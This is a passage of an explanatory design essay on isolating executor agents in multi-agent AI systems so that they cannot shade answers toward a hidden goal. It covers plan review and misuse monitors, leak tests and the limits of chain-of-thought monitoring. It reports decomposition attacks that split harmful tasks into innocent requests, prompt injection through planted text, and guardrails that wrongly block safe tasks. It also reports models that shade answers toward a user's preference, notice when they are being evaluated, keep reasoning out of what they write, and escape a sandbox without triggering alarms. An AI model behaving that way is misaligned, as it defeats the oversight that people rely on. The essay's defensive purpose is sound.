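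Checking plans can also block legitimate work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the safety classifier Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18.4% of safe robot tasks when it checked the plan, compared with 2.7% at the earlier perception stage. The paper suggests this is because concrete actions look riskier out of context. An overseer who sees the purpose alongside the subquestions should make this mistake less often.

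A refusal at this stage must stop the run. Arora and colleagues found that Magentic-One had no instruction to halt if its planner refused to produce a plan, and called the executors anyway. On one set of openly harmful tasks, executors' refusals stopped 52% of the attempts and the planner's stopped 3.5%. The committee can't count on its executors to refuse in this way, because they don't know the final goal.

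Plan approval can miss harm in two ways. A client can lie about the purpose, in which case the overseer approves the plan based on false information. The danger may also appear only during the work, as in the tasks that Ding and colleagues used, where nothing in the request was wrong.

### A reviewer that sees the whole sequence

A separate model can monitor for harm that develops after approval. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares such reviewers on 582 harmful tasks that a user had divided into innocent-looking requests, and on 583 harmless controls. The table shows results for one small open model, Gemma 4 26B, in four reviewing roles. AUC is the probability that a random harmful transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. The last two columns use settings that flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

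| What the reviewer read and judged | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far, judging the intent of the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another call had selected from everything so far | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

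Seeing the whole sequence cut the share of missed tasks from 22% to about 5%. Executors, by contrast, did not refuse more when they could see one another's work. The experiments used different models and tasks, but a model that only judges may well detect what a model working on a subtask misses.

The first flag counted as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Most mistimed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag interrupts the committee unnecessarily, but that is better than the committee learning about the harm afterwards. On most of the models tested, reviewers that judged actions also flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

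Even a 10% false-alarm rate would create a lot of work. If 10 of every 10,000 tasks are harmful, a reviewer that catches 96% of them produces 9 or 10 correct flags and about 999 false ones. The overseer would have to flag fewer tasks and miss more of the harmful ones, or have a better reviewer check the flagged tasks first.

These figures may also overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because the same small model wrote the agent's side of every transcript. The transcripts also came from one agent that received all the requests in a single conversation. In a system with separate executors, no executor's transcript contains the full sequence, so Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the decomposer's transcript, which contains every subquestion it sent out. The reviewer should also see what the executors do, because when the harmful instruction came from a planted text, a reviewer that judged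 only the intent of the requests did little better than chance (AUC 0.52), while one that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985.

Reviewing after every step adds a lot of reading in long tasks, because the reviewer rereads the whole history each time. With 100 steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of text, compared with 100 for a single review at the end. For the committee's four questions, the total is only 10 questions' worth instead of 4, so repeated reviews are feasible.

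If a client spreads related requests over several runs, even the decomposer's transcript is incomplete. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor combining weak signals from many separate contexts caught misuse about 30% earlier than one that read each context alone. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

The reviewer has access to the goal, so its messages can reveal it. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) reads the original instruction and, when it blocks an action, explains why to the agent, which then tries again. The explanation helps an ordinary agent finish its work, but it would reveal something about the goal to an isolated executor. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that blocks an unsafe call without explaining why. Even a silent block reveals a little about the goal if it happens for some goals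 and not for others. The committee's reviewer should therefore pause the run and report to the overseer, without sending the executor anything.

### Letting executors ask or decline

Executors should still be free to refuse, since some subquestions are objectionable whatever their purpose. The result form can include "Declined" as well as "Unknown", with a reason that goes to the overseer. This doesn't weaken the executors' isolation, because the information flows upwards.

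An executor's right to decline offers little protection if the decomposer can keep asking new executors until one agrees, just as it could keep asking until one omitted the 23-month loan. Arora and colleagues saw systems continue after an executor had refused or warned, in up to 4.7% of runs on dangerous code. Software should treat the first refusal as binding until the overseer has reviewed it.

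Questions about the purpose of a task are harder to allow. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) lets executors request a change to their task or ask to stop, but its template also shows them the original question. The committee could allow such requests without showing executors the original question. If the lawsuits executor asks why anyone wants a claimant's home address, the overseer can respond by reviewing the plan again, without telling the executor the reason.

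An answer to an executor's question helps the executor judge harm only if it differs between harmful and harmless goals, and any such answer reveals something about the goal. A standard reply such as "the overseer has approved this" is the same for every task, so it reveals nothing about the goal and gives the executor no basis for refusing harmful tasks. It may also make the executor less cautious.

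### Revealing the purpose of sensitive subtasks

For a few subtasks, such as reading private records or doing something irreversible, the overseer may decide that letting the executor make an informed refusal matters more than isolation. It can then tell the executor only the broad category of the goal. If there are 16 equally likely kinds of goal sorted into 4 categories, this raises the executor's chance of guessing the exact goal from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. Each category should contain goals that are similarly acceptable but favour different answers. For example, "Assessing F for a transaction" covers buyers, sellers and lenders, so the executor still can't tell whether a high or low debt figure would be welcome.

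The overseer can also use separate executors to decide whether a subtask should proceed and to carry it out. The first learns the purpose, looks at the records and says only whether to proceed, while the second answers the subquestion without learning the purpose. This keeps the second executor's answer isolated but requires an extra call. It would suit dangers that appear during the work, because the informed executor can compare what it finds with what the client wanted. The experiments support this only in part. Seeing the original request helped greatly in the test by Ding and colleagues, but agents that all saw the goal were no safer on code.

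*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues against relying on refusals at all. An agent's input usually doesn't show what its user intends or has the authority to do, so training can't teach the model to judge this. The paper recommends giving each agent only the authority its task requires and enforcing that limit outside the model. The committee's separate workspaces already enforce much of this limit. An executor that can only read F's accounts and fill in a form can't send a message, move money or delete a file, whatever the client intends.

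Such limits don't help if the harm lies in what the client learns from four accurate answers. The recomposer, which sees the goal and all the subanswers, is then the last model that can refuse. Its instructions should let it withhold the recommendation and refer the case to the overseer, even if they otherwise require it to accept the subanswers as correct.

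## Measuring what isolation costs in capability

Every safeguard described so far withholds information from the executors, which may make their work worse. With the 2023 model, accuracy fell from 86.0% with chain of thought to 81.8% with isolated subquestions. A single figure like this combines several losses in accuracy that have different causes and remedies.

Suppose F's loan agreement lets the bank demand immediate repayment if F loses a large lawsuit, and a former supplier is suing F for a large sum. The debts executor reads only the accounts and lists the loan under its normal due date in month 23. The lawsuits executor reports the claim but has no information about the loan. Both subanswers are correct, but the committee doesn't learn that F may have to repay the loan much sooner. This omission results from missing context, as did part of the drop in performance when researchers hid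 the tests from coding agents. The overseer can reduce such omissions by declaring the loan agreement as an input and adding a field for events that would bring repayment forward.

Repeated work raises expense more than it reduces accuracy. If the executors for revenue, debts and lawsuits each read the same annual report of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the system processes 300,000 tokens instead of the 100,000 a single agent could have read.

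Isolation also makes it harder to notice that the plan is wrong. Isolated executors are unlikely to point out a gap such as the missing question about pensions, so the overseer and the recomposer have to find it. The last drawback, that errors multiply, is the easiest to calculate.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a larger plan has 20 subquestions, each executor is right 98% of the time, and the recommendation is sound only if all 20 subanswers are right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. For the committee's four questions, the probability is 92%.

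A single agent that works through 20 steps makes errors too, so splitting the task doesn't create this problem. Isolation does remove one way of catching errors, because an agent that has done all the work might notice that two of its answers conflict. But self-contained subquestions make another remedy easy: software can put each one to three executors and take the majority answer. A three-way vote is right if at least two executors are right:

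0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 = 99.88%

All 20 subanswers are then right about 98% of the time, for three times as many calls.

This calculation assumes that the three executors err independently, but copies of one model reading the same text often make the same mistake. If all three share half of their errors, the figure for 20 subanswers is only 81%. Voting also increases the rate of any mistake that each executor makes more than half the time. If executors omit the 23-month loan 20% of the time, a three-way vote omits it about 10% of the time. If they omit it 60% of the time, the vote omits it 65% of the time.

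Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took voting much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error. Models that tackle the whole puzzle alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks but fail almost completely with more.

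MAKER uses separate calls for each move and gives them only the information that move requires. It keeps making calls until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 98% and k = 3, this probability is 99.999%. All 20 subanswers in the larger plan would then be right 99.98% of the time, with an average of just over three calls per question. To reduce the errors that calls share, MAKER also discards replies with warning signs such as a wrong format, since a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

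MAKER shows that extreme decomposition can work even with fairly small models, but the puzzle suits it unusually well because each move has a clear right answer and the next call needs very little information about earlier moves. Meyerson and colleagues also took the list of steps as given and left open how to find a good decomposition.

Without error correction, accuracy can fall quickly as decompositions get deeper. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3 evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, with separate steps for splitting each problem and combining the results. Accuracy was 22.0% with one level of functions, 5.7% with two and 0.9% with three. Answering directly was less accurate, at 2.8%, 0.6% and 0%.

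Parts that work separately may also fail when combined. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests used several features at once. Nearly all the programs did well on the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. These agents had the full specification, so isolation didn't cause the failures. In the committee's case, checking the loan and the lawsuit separately doesn't check how one affects the other.

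### Ought's experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared notes document to someone new. The relay ended when a player found the correct answer, which the website could confirm. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

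The volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought thought one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. This suggests that the relay took more working time than solo work, but some problems received far more time than others, and Ought did not rigorously compare the two. It concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than solo work on these problems.

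Handovers used up much of the time. One participant recalled needing a whole turn to read a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, a mistake in one line of code survived all 41 players because ten minutes was too short to find it.

Players could see the original problem and all the earlier notes, so the relay measured the effects of short turns and handovers, not of hiding the goal. By one participant's account, progress mostly didn't accumulate until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. An isolated executor couldn't do that, which gives the overseer more control but makes getting an answer less likely.

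A later experiment by Ought (2020) did restrict what each person saw. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with quotations and sometimes subclaims, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

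| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Share of true claims accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judging arguments one step at a time worked better than guessing, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. The results are also fragile, because Ought's 2,722 judgments covered only 49 arguments and it chose the thresholds in the table after seeing the data. With two other settings, the accuracy of the longest version fell to 59% and 55%, partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

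At one of those settings, the system accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Judges also lacked context that was scattered across a review. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Details elsewhere in the review suggested that they were adults, but no short quotation made this clear. A lawsuits executor that receives only extracts from court papers could make a similar mistake. The experiment had no comparison group that judged whole arguments, so it can't show how much accuracy the judges lost by seeing one step at a time.

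### How much context executors need

*AOrchestra* tested directly how much context to give executors. It used 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Executors received their instruction with no further context, with everything the orchestrator knew, or with context that the orchestrator had selected. The published percentages for each difficulty level imply these numbers of solved tasks:

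| | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | Total (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 |
| All context | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 |
| Selected context | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 |

The totals work out to 84%, 84% and 92%, but the paper reports averages of 86%, 84% and 96%. The counts for each level are safer to use because every count is a whole number of tasks.

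Executors given selected context did best, but a lead of four tasks is weak evidence. Even if they solved every task that another group solved and four more, chance alone would produce a four-to-none split one time in eight. Giving executors all the context was no better overall than giving them no extra context, perhaps because irrelevant material distracted them.

The "no context" executors apparently still received the final goal. The experiment changed only the "Context" field, and the GAIA prompt in the appendix has a separate field headed "Original Question (for reference)". The results therefore show how withholding earlier findings affects performance when executors have the goal. They don't show what happens when the goal is withheld too.

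One of the paper's examples shows why earlier findings matter. The task was to count how many figures in a museum's set of twelve zodiac animals had a visible hand. The first executor looked up the wrong catalogue numbers, so the orchestrator told the second not to use them. The fifth discovered that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves before running out of time, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. The tenth attempt completed the task. The committee could pass on similar findings as declared inputs. For example, the overseer could tell a second debts executor, without mentioning the purchase, that page 40 of the accounts contains outdated figures.

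### Developers who disagree about sharing context

Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took different positions on multi-agent systems in 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends subagents to investigate different parts of a topic. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the advantage may have come from using more tokens. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

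Anthropic considered this design a poor fit for tasks in which agents must share context or depend heavily on one another. According to course slides from UT Austin, it also found that vague requests led subagents to duplicate searches and leave gaps. An approved subquestion with a clear scope should reduce that duplication.

Cognition advised developers to share the full record of an agent's work, not just individual messages. Its second principle, quoted in *Context Engineering* (2025), was that "Actions carry implicit decisions", and that these decisions cause trouble when they conflict. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), co-founder Walden Yan compared splitting a task to a game of telephone. His example was a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* explains that if one agent designs the background and another the bird,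 the result may be a Mario-style world with a photorealistic bird.

The committee would have a similar problem if one executor reported in euros by calendar year and another in dollars by financial year. Full sharing might prevent this, but it would also reveal the goal and the other subanswers. The overseer can instead specify the currency and dates in every subquestion. This only prevents conflicts that somebody anticipates, while full sharing can also expose unexpected ones.

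The two companies' positions have since moved closer together. In April 2026, Cognition announced that it had added a few multi-agent processes to Devin. According to a summary on gu-log, one agent still does all the writing, while others contribute ideas or criticism. One of the other agents reviews code without the writer's context and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML. These figures don't show whether a reviewer with more context would find fewer bugs.

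Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work only where the context can be truly isolated, as with separate research topics or components with a clear interface. Planning, writing and testing the same feature don't qualify. When Anthropic tried giving agents separate software roles, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Its multi-agent systems typically used 3–10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The committee's four questions mostly resemble separate research topics, but they aren't fully separate, because one clause links the loan to the lawsuit.

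### Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams

A team of agents that uses ten times as much computation as a single agent should do better even if its design adds nothing. Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both the same total budget of reasoning tokens. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the team design closest to the committee's, a planner proposes roughly independent subtasks, workers solve them in parallel, and another model call combines the results.

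With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and this team 34.2%. The single agent scored 2.5 to 8 points higher with every model on both question sets. At every budget above 100 tokens, a single agent was either best or statistically tied with the best system. Some teams did better at 100 tokens, but that budget was too small for either kind of system to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Whatever a team can work out from M, an ideal single agent can work out too, by first producing M from C. It follows that:

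I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising or dividing the context can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models do worse with long or cluttered contexts, so a team with clean extracts may do better than a single agent. Similarly, removing the chair's email can improve a real agent's answer even though it takes information away. The argument also doesn't cover a team that finds more information by running extra searches.

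Results on financial analysis were more favourable to teams. Fortune (2025) reports a study by Google researchers in which a team with a central coordinator performed 80% better than a single agent, while agents working in parallel without a coordinator performed 57% better. This is encouraging for a committee assessing a firm, but the reported comparison was about coordination, not whether the agents knew the goal.

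*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) addresses another source of unfairness by running single-agent and multi-agent workflows on the same tasks, with the same tools and scoring, and recording token use as well as accuracy. Without such controls, a multi-agent team may score higher because it has a better search tool. The best evidence of how much isolation itself reduces capability is still the comparisons of shared and isolated calls described earlier, where the gap was just under 4 points.

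### Can people split hard problems without losing something crucial?

In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people can't, in general, split hard intellectual problems into small, self-contained pieces. He accepted that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But a large problem contains many subproblems, and a single one that can't be split without losing a crucial consideration may spoil the result. He described the essay as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions.

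Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. He expects the contract they write together to usually be worse than one written by someone who knows both. An engineer who agreed with him had often worked on every part of a project, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and someone responsible only for the laser wouldn't find it.

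Other researchers replied that human organisations are a poor guide to AI systems. Copies of one model may have fewer conflicting interests than employees do, and designers can develop an elaborate procedure once and use it with every copy. Wentworth doubted the first point because he had seen many coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared the same aims. He thought the main difficulty was often getting the right information to the right person. He accepted the second point but wanted people to test such procedures.

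Another reply was that large companies achieve things no individual can. Wentworth answered that they also put in far more hours, and that the real question is whether they could succeed if each person did only a small, simple task. The relay experiment seems to support him, but its ten-minute turns are a severe limit. Before the relays began, one critic predicted that they would struggle, and would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

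Wentworth raised a further problem with large trees of workers. A worker far down the tree might ignore its question and send up an urgent, persuasive message for whoever asked the original question. Each level might pass the message on because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. The committee's fixed result forms offer some protection against this.

Wentworth was objecting to the hope that nearly any problem could be solved this way, including making AI safe. The committee needs much less, because its plan only has to work for buying firms, its executors can read whole documents, and the recomposer can handle parts of the decision that don't split. His objection still applies to connections that nobody foresaw, such as the clause that links the loan to the lawsuit. MAKER's success doesn't answer this objection, because people supplied the steps of the puzzle in advance.

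### Features that predict the cost

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the following predictions are judgements from the evidence as a whole.

| | Isolation probably costs little | Isolation probably costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Links between parts | Few, and known in advance | Many, or discovered during the work |
| Order of work | Somebody can list the steps beforehand | Each finding changes the next question |
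| Evidence | One figure or passage settles the question | The answer depends on a whole document, or on something absent from it |
| Type of answer | Clearly right or wrong, so that voting helps | A judgement on which careful people disagree |
| Length of inputs | Too long or cluttered for one agent to use well | Short enough for one agent to use easily |

The question about F's debts suits isolation well once its form covers events that bring repayment forward. An executor can find most of the answer in the accounts, and different executors should reach the same figures. The lawsuits question is harder to isolate because predicting how a case will end takes judgement that may depend on the whole file.

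Isolation is likely to hurt the answer about sale prices most, because which firms count as similar depends on what the committee wants from F. A rival packaging firm is a good comparison if the committee wants F's factories, but a distributor may be better if it wants F's customers. The overseer can state the criteria in the subquestion, which reveals more about the purchase, or ask for a broad list of sales and let the recomposer choose the relevant ones.

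## Testing a finished pipeline and deciding whether to isolate

Four tests show whether isolation works in a finished system and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The first three check whether the final goal leaks to the executors. The last compares isolated executors with executors that are told the goal, so its result means little until any leaks are fixed.

The overseer should repeat the tests whenever the engineers add an agent or change the underlying software. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with agents arranged in different ways. Private facts surfaced about equally often in every arrangement (60.6–62.8%), but disclosure to agents that the arrangement added rose from 0% to 52.2%. Leakage varied 150-fold when only the software framework changed.

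### Change the goal and compare the subanswers

The testers prepare two complete tasks, such as buying F and deciding whether a bank should lend to F, each with its own emails, folders and stored notes. They use the same approved subquestions in both tasks, so the executors receive identical text. Then they run both tasks many times and compare the subanswers.

Computer scientists have long looked for leaks by comparing pairs of runs that differ only in a secret. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) generated random pairs of small programs that differed only in their secret values, ran them, and checked whether the public results matched. Their best methods quickly produced simple counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. They used testing to catch most errors before attempting a proof. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies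 the idea to language-model agents. In one example, an agent that knows an account number reads a malicious email. Running the agent twice on the same email with different account numbers produces different outside requests, which proves the leak.

Hriţcu and colleagues also found that checking each step of a run can be much more effective than checking only its final result. The committee's testers should therefore start by extending the comparison of workspaces to everything else the debts executor receives. This comparison reveals any difference in the input immediately, whereas detecting its effect on the answers might take hundreds of runs.

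To compare the answers themselves, the testers need rates rather than single replies. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows how counting disagreements can mislead. Suppose the executor omits the 23-month loan in 50% of runs for the purchase and 60% of runs for the bank. A purchase run and a bank run then disagree half the time, but so do two purchase runs, so the difference appears only in the omission rates. Detecting a difference in rates also takes many runs. With 100 runs per goal, a rise from 20% to 30% is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 runs per goal, it is about 3.3.

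Harmless details can also change the answers. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven models the same evidence in different orders and asked them to allow or block an agent's proposed action. Six changed their decision on 17–91% of the 98 actions. The testers should therefore shuffle the order of F's documents in the same way for both goals, and measure how much two batches with the same goal differ. Using one fixed order would make the runs repeatable but hide the effect of the order. The testers should also compare each question separately, because opposite changes can cancel in an average. In another experiment by Bounite and Iklassov, an irrelevant setting changed up to 17% of an agent's individual results but moved its overall score by at most 5 points.

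A pass means that the surroundings the testers varied had no detectable effect on the answers. The test doesn't cover the wording of the subquestions, which the testers held fixed, or any goals they didn't try.

### Ask a strong model to guess the goal

For the next test, the decomposer writes its own subquestions. The testers prepare 400 tasks about different firms, 100 for each of four goals: buying the firm, lending to it, supplying it and auditing it. For each task, they collect everything one executor sees and ask a strong model which of the four goals the task serves. *SNEAK* (2026), a test of how well models communicate without giving away a secret word, shuffles the answer options because models can favour particular labels. It also records the probability the guesser assigns to the right answer, which captures weak hints that a count of correct guesses would miss.

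Blind guessing would be right 25% of the time. Suppose the model is right in 136 of the 400 tasks, or 34%. The standard error of a blind guesser's score is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 2.2 points

The result is 9 points above chance, or about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. This calculation requires 400 separate tasks, because asking about 10 subquestions 40 times each would mostly repeat the same 10 guesses.

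Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate into a minimum amount of leakage. Let e be the share of wrong guesses, here 0.66, and M the number of goals. The uncertainty that remains about the goal is then at most:

h(e) + e × log₂(M − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With these numbers, the limit is 0.925 + 0.66 × 1.585 = 1.971 bits. Four equally likely goals have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, so the executor's input reveals at least 0.029 bits. Sampling error makes this minimum uncertain. If the true success rate were 29.4%, near the bottom of the 95% range, the minimum would be only 0.007 bits.

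The true leakage may be much larger than 0.03 bits. Suppose the decomposer states the goal outright in 12% of subquestions and reveals nothing in the rest. A guesser would be right in 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 34% of tasks, as before, but the average leakage would be 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 bits, eight times the minimum. If the decomposer used a code that the executor knew and the guesser only partly understood, the leakage could reach the full 2 bits. The testers should therefore read the subquestions behind the most confident correct guesses before concluding that the leak is small.

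They also need to know which goal produced each subquestion. According to *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), the exact frequency of each message an agent sends isn't enough to determine how much it leaks. If half of all questions about debts begin with "List" and half with "State", the choice may be random, or "List" may be used only when the goal is a purchase. Someone who sees only the questions can't distinguish the two cases.

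A score near 25% shows only that this guesser found little in this sample. At the usual 5% threshold, the test would miss a true success rate of 27% about three times in four. A better guesser might also score much higher, as the stronger observer did when Gurung and colleagues ran MosaicLeaks. If executors share memory, the testers need another round in which the guesser sees all their inputs together. They should also repeat the test with the chair's preference as the secret.

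### Plant a marker in the hidden material

During a run, an executor might reach hidden material by a route that its recorded input doesn't show. To find such routes, the testers put a different invented name in each piece of hidden material, such as "Project Larkspur" in the committee's request and "Project Tamarind" in the draft recommendation. Software then searches the executors' answers, tool requests and logs for these names. Any name it finds shows where the leak began.

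The testers should first confirm that the search works by giving a marker to one executor and asking it to summarise what it has read. If no marker then turns up in 300 real runs, they can be about 95% confident that executors repeat one in fewer than 1% of runs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

This gives little evidence about executors that read the material without repeating it. A debts executor could see the draft, omit the awkward loan and never mention Larkspur. A marker that belongs in the answer is harder to ignore. In a test task, the hidden draft might list an invented debt of €4.17 million to a nonexistent lender. Only an executor that has read the draft, and not just the accounts, would then have a reason to include the debt.

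Comparing texts can pick up fainter traces. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) has a model pick which of two texts was written by an AI with a particular secret word, then tests its score against the 50% expected from guessing. The committee's testers could do the same with pairs of subanswers, one from a run with the chair's hopes in the hidden material and one from a run without them.

### Give the executors the full task

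Once the leak tests find nothing, the remaining question is whether isolation improves the answers. The testers run the same subquestions with executors that know different amounts:

- only the subquestion and its declared inputs
- the final goal as well
- the final goal, the preferred answer and how the recommendation will be scored

They then measure quality and shading. Quality is the share of subanswers that match an accountant's lists, as judged by someone who doesn't know what each executor was told. Shading is the change in an answer when the goal or preference changes but the facts don't. It is best measured on items that allow more than one defensible treatment, such as the extendable loan.

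Running every version on the same tasks makes small differences easier to detect. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) used this design to compare a single agent with a team of three that passed along only public information. It recorded both leaks of private facts and omissions of public ones, so a team couldn't look good just by saying less. With Llama 3.1 70B, the team's rate of leaking private information was 26.5 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

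Suppose the committee's testers use 200 tasks. Informed executors are right and isolated ones wrong in 18 tasks, and the reverse happens in 6. Only these 24 tasks distinguish the two groups, and if isolation had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Isolation therefore results in about 12 fewer correct answers in 200 tasks, a drop of 6 percentage points. The testers also measure shading. Executors that know the chair's view omit the extendable loan in 35% of tasks if the chair wants the deal and 15% if the chair opposes it. Executors that know only the goal omit it in 31% of purchases and 19% of bank loans. Hiding the chair's view reduces the shading from 20 percentage points to 12, and hiding the goal as well should remove the rest.

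These invented results favour full isolation for the debts question, especially if adding the loan agreement to the declared inputs recovers some of the 6 points. If executors that knew only the goal had shown no shading, hiding the goal would have reduced accuracy without any benefit.

The test may understate shading if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. This problem mainly affects informed executors, because the invented committee and its emails may look artificial.

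### Reading the executors' reasoning instead

The main alternative to isolation is to let executors know the goal and have a second model review their reasoning. If the debts executor writes, "The chair wants this deal, so I'll leave out the loan", the reviewer stops the run. The executor keeps the context that isolation removes, and the reviewer can catch careless work and bad habits from training, which isolation doesn't prevent.

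The approach fails if the executor reaches its decision without writing down the reason. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in December 2026 that many properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. They measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

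An analyst can decide whether to count an extendable loan in perhaps a minute. If the mathematics results are any guide, a current model could let the chair's wishes affect its answer without writing any of its reasoning down. Even the older model in the 2023 experiment never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning while following it. For short subquestions like this one, isolation is the stronger safeguard because it works whether or not the written reasoning shows what influenced the answer.

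This advantage is likely to grow. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better base models reason better without writing out their steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

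Reading the reasoning is more useful for long tasks. AISI still considers monitoring valuable where misconduct is hard to hide or needs extended reasoning. In its test of escapes from a weak simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. It had access only to actions, so these figures don't measure how well reading the reasoning would have worked.

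The committee can also combine the methods by having a reviewer check an isolated executor's reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be for an acquisition". If these remarks are more common for purchases than for bank loans, the goal is probably leaking. If they are equally common, the executor is just guessing.

### Choosing how much to hide

The overseer can make this choice for each subquestion separately:

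1. Hide the preferred answer and the grader by default. An executor rarely needs either to do honest work.
2. If the executor itself must judge whether an action is harmful or authorised, tell it the purpose and show it the evidence.
3. Otherwise, hide the final goal if knowing it shades the answers and the loss of quality is acceptable once the executor has all its declared inputs.
4. Keep the goal hidden only if the leak tests find nothing. An executor that can work out the goal may shade its answers anyway, so the committee would lose useful context for little protection.

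For the purchase of F, this means fully isolating the executors for revenue, debts and lawsuits, and declaring the loan agreement as an input where the answer depends on it. The wording of the question about sale prices already suggests a sale, so the overseer can tell that executor what kind of comparison the committee needs, but not that the chair wants the deal or how anyone will score the recommendation.

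A long software change, such as moving a company's billing system to a new database, calls for hiding only the preferred answer and the grader. The executors that write the code need to know the purpose of the change because they make many small design decisions that depend on it, and nobody can list those decisions in advance. But they shouldn't see or control the final tests, and the executor that checks whether every invoice was copied correctly doesn't need to know that a manager hopes to finish by Friday.

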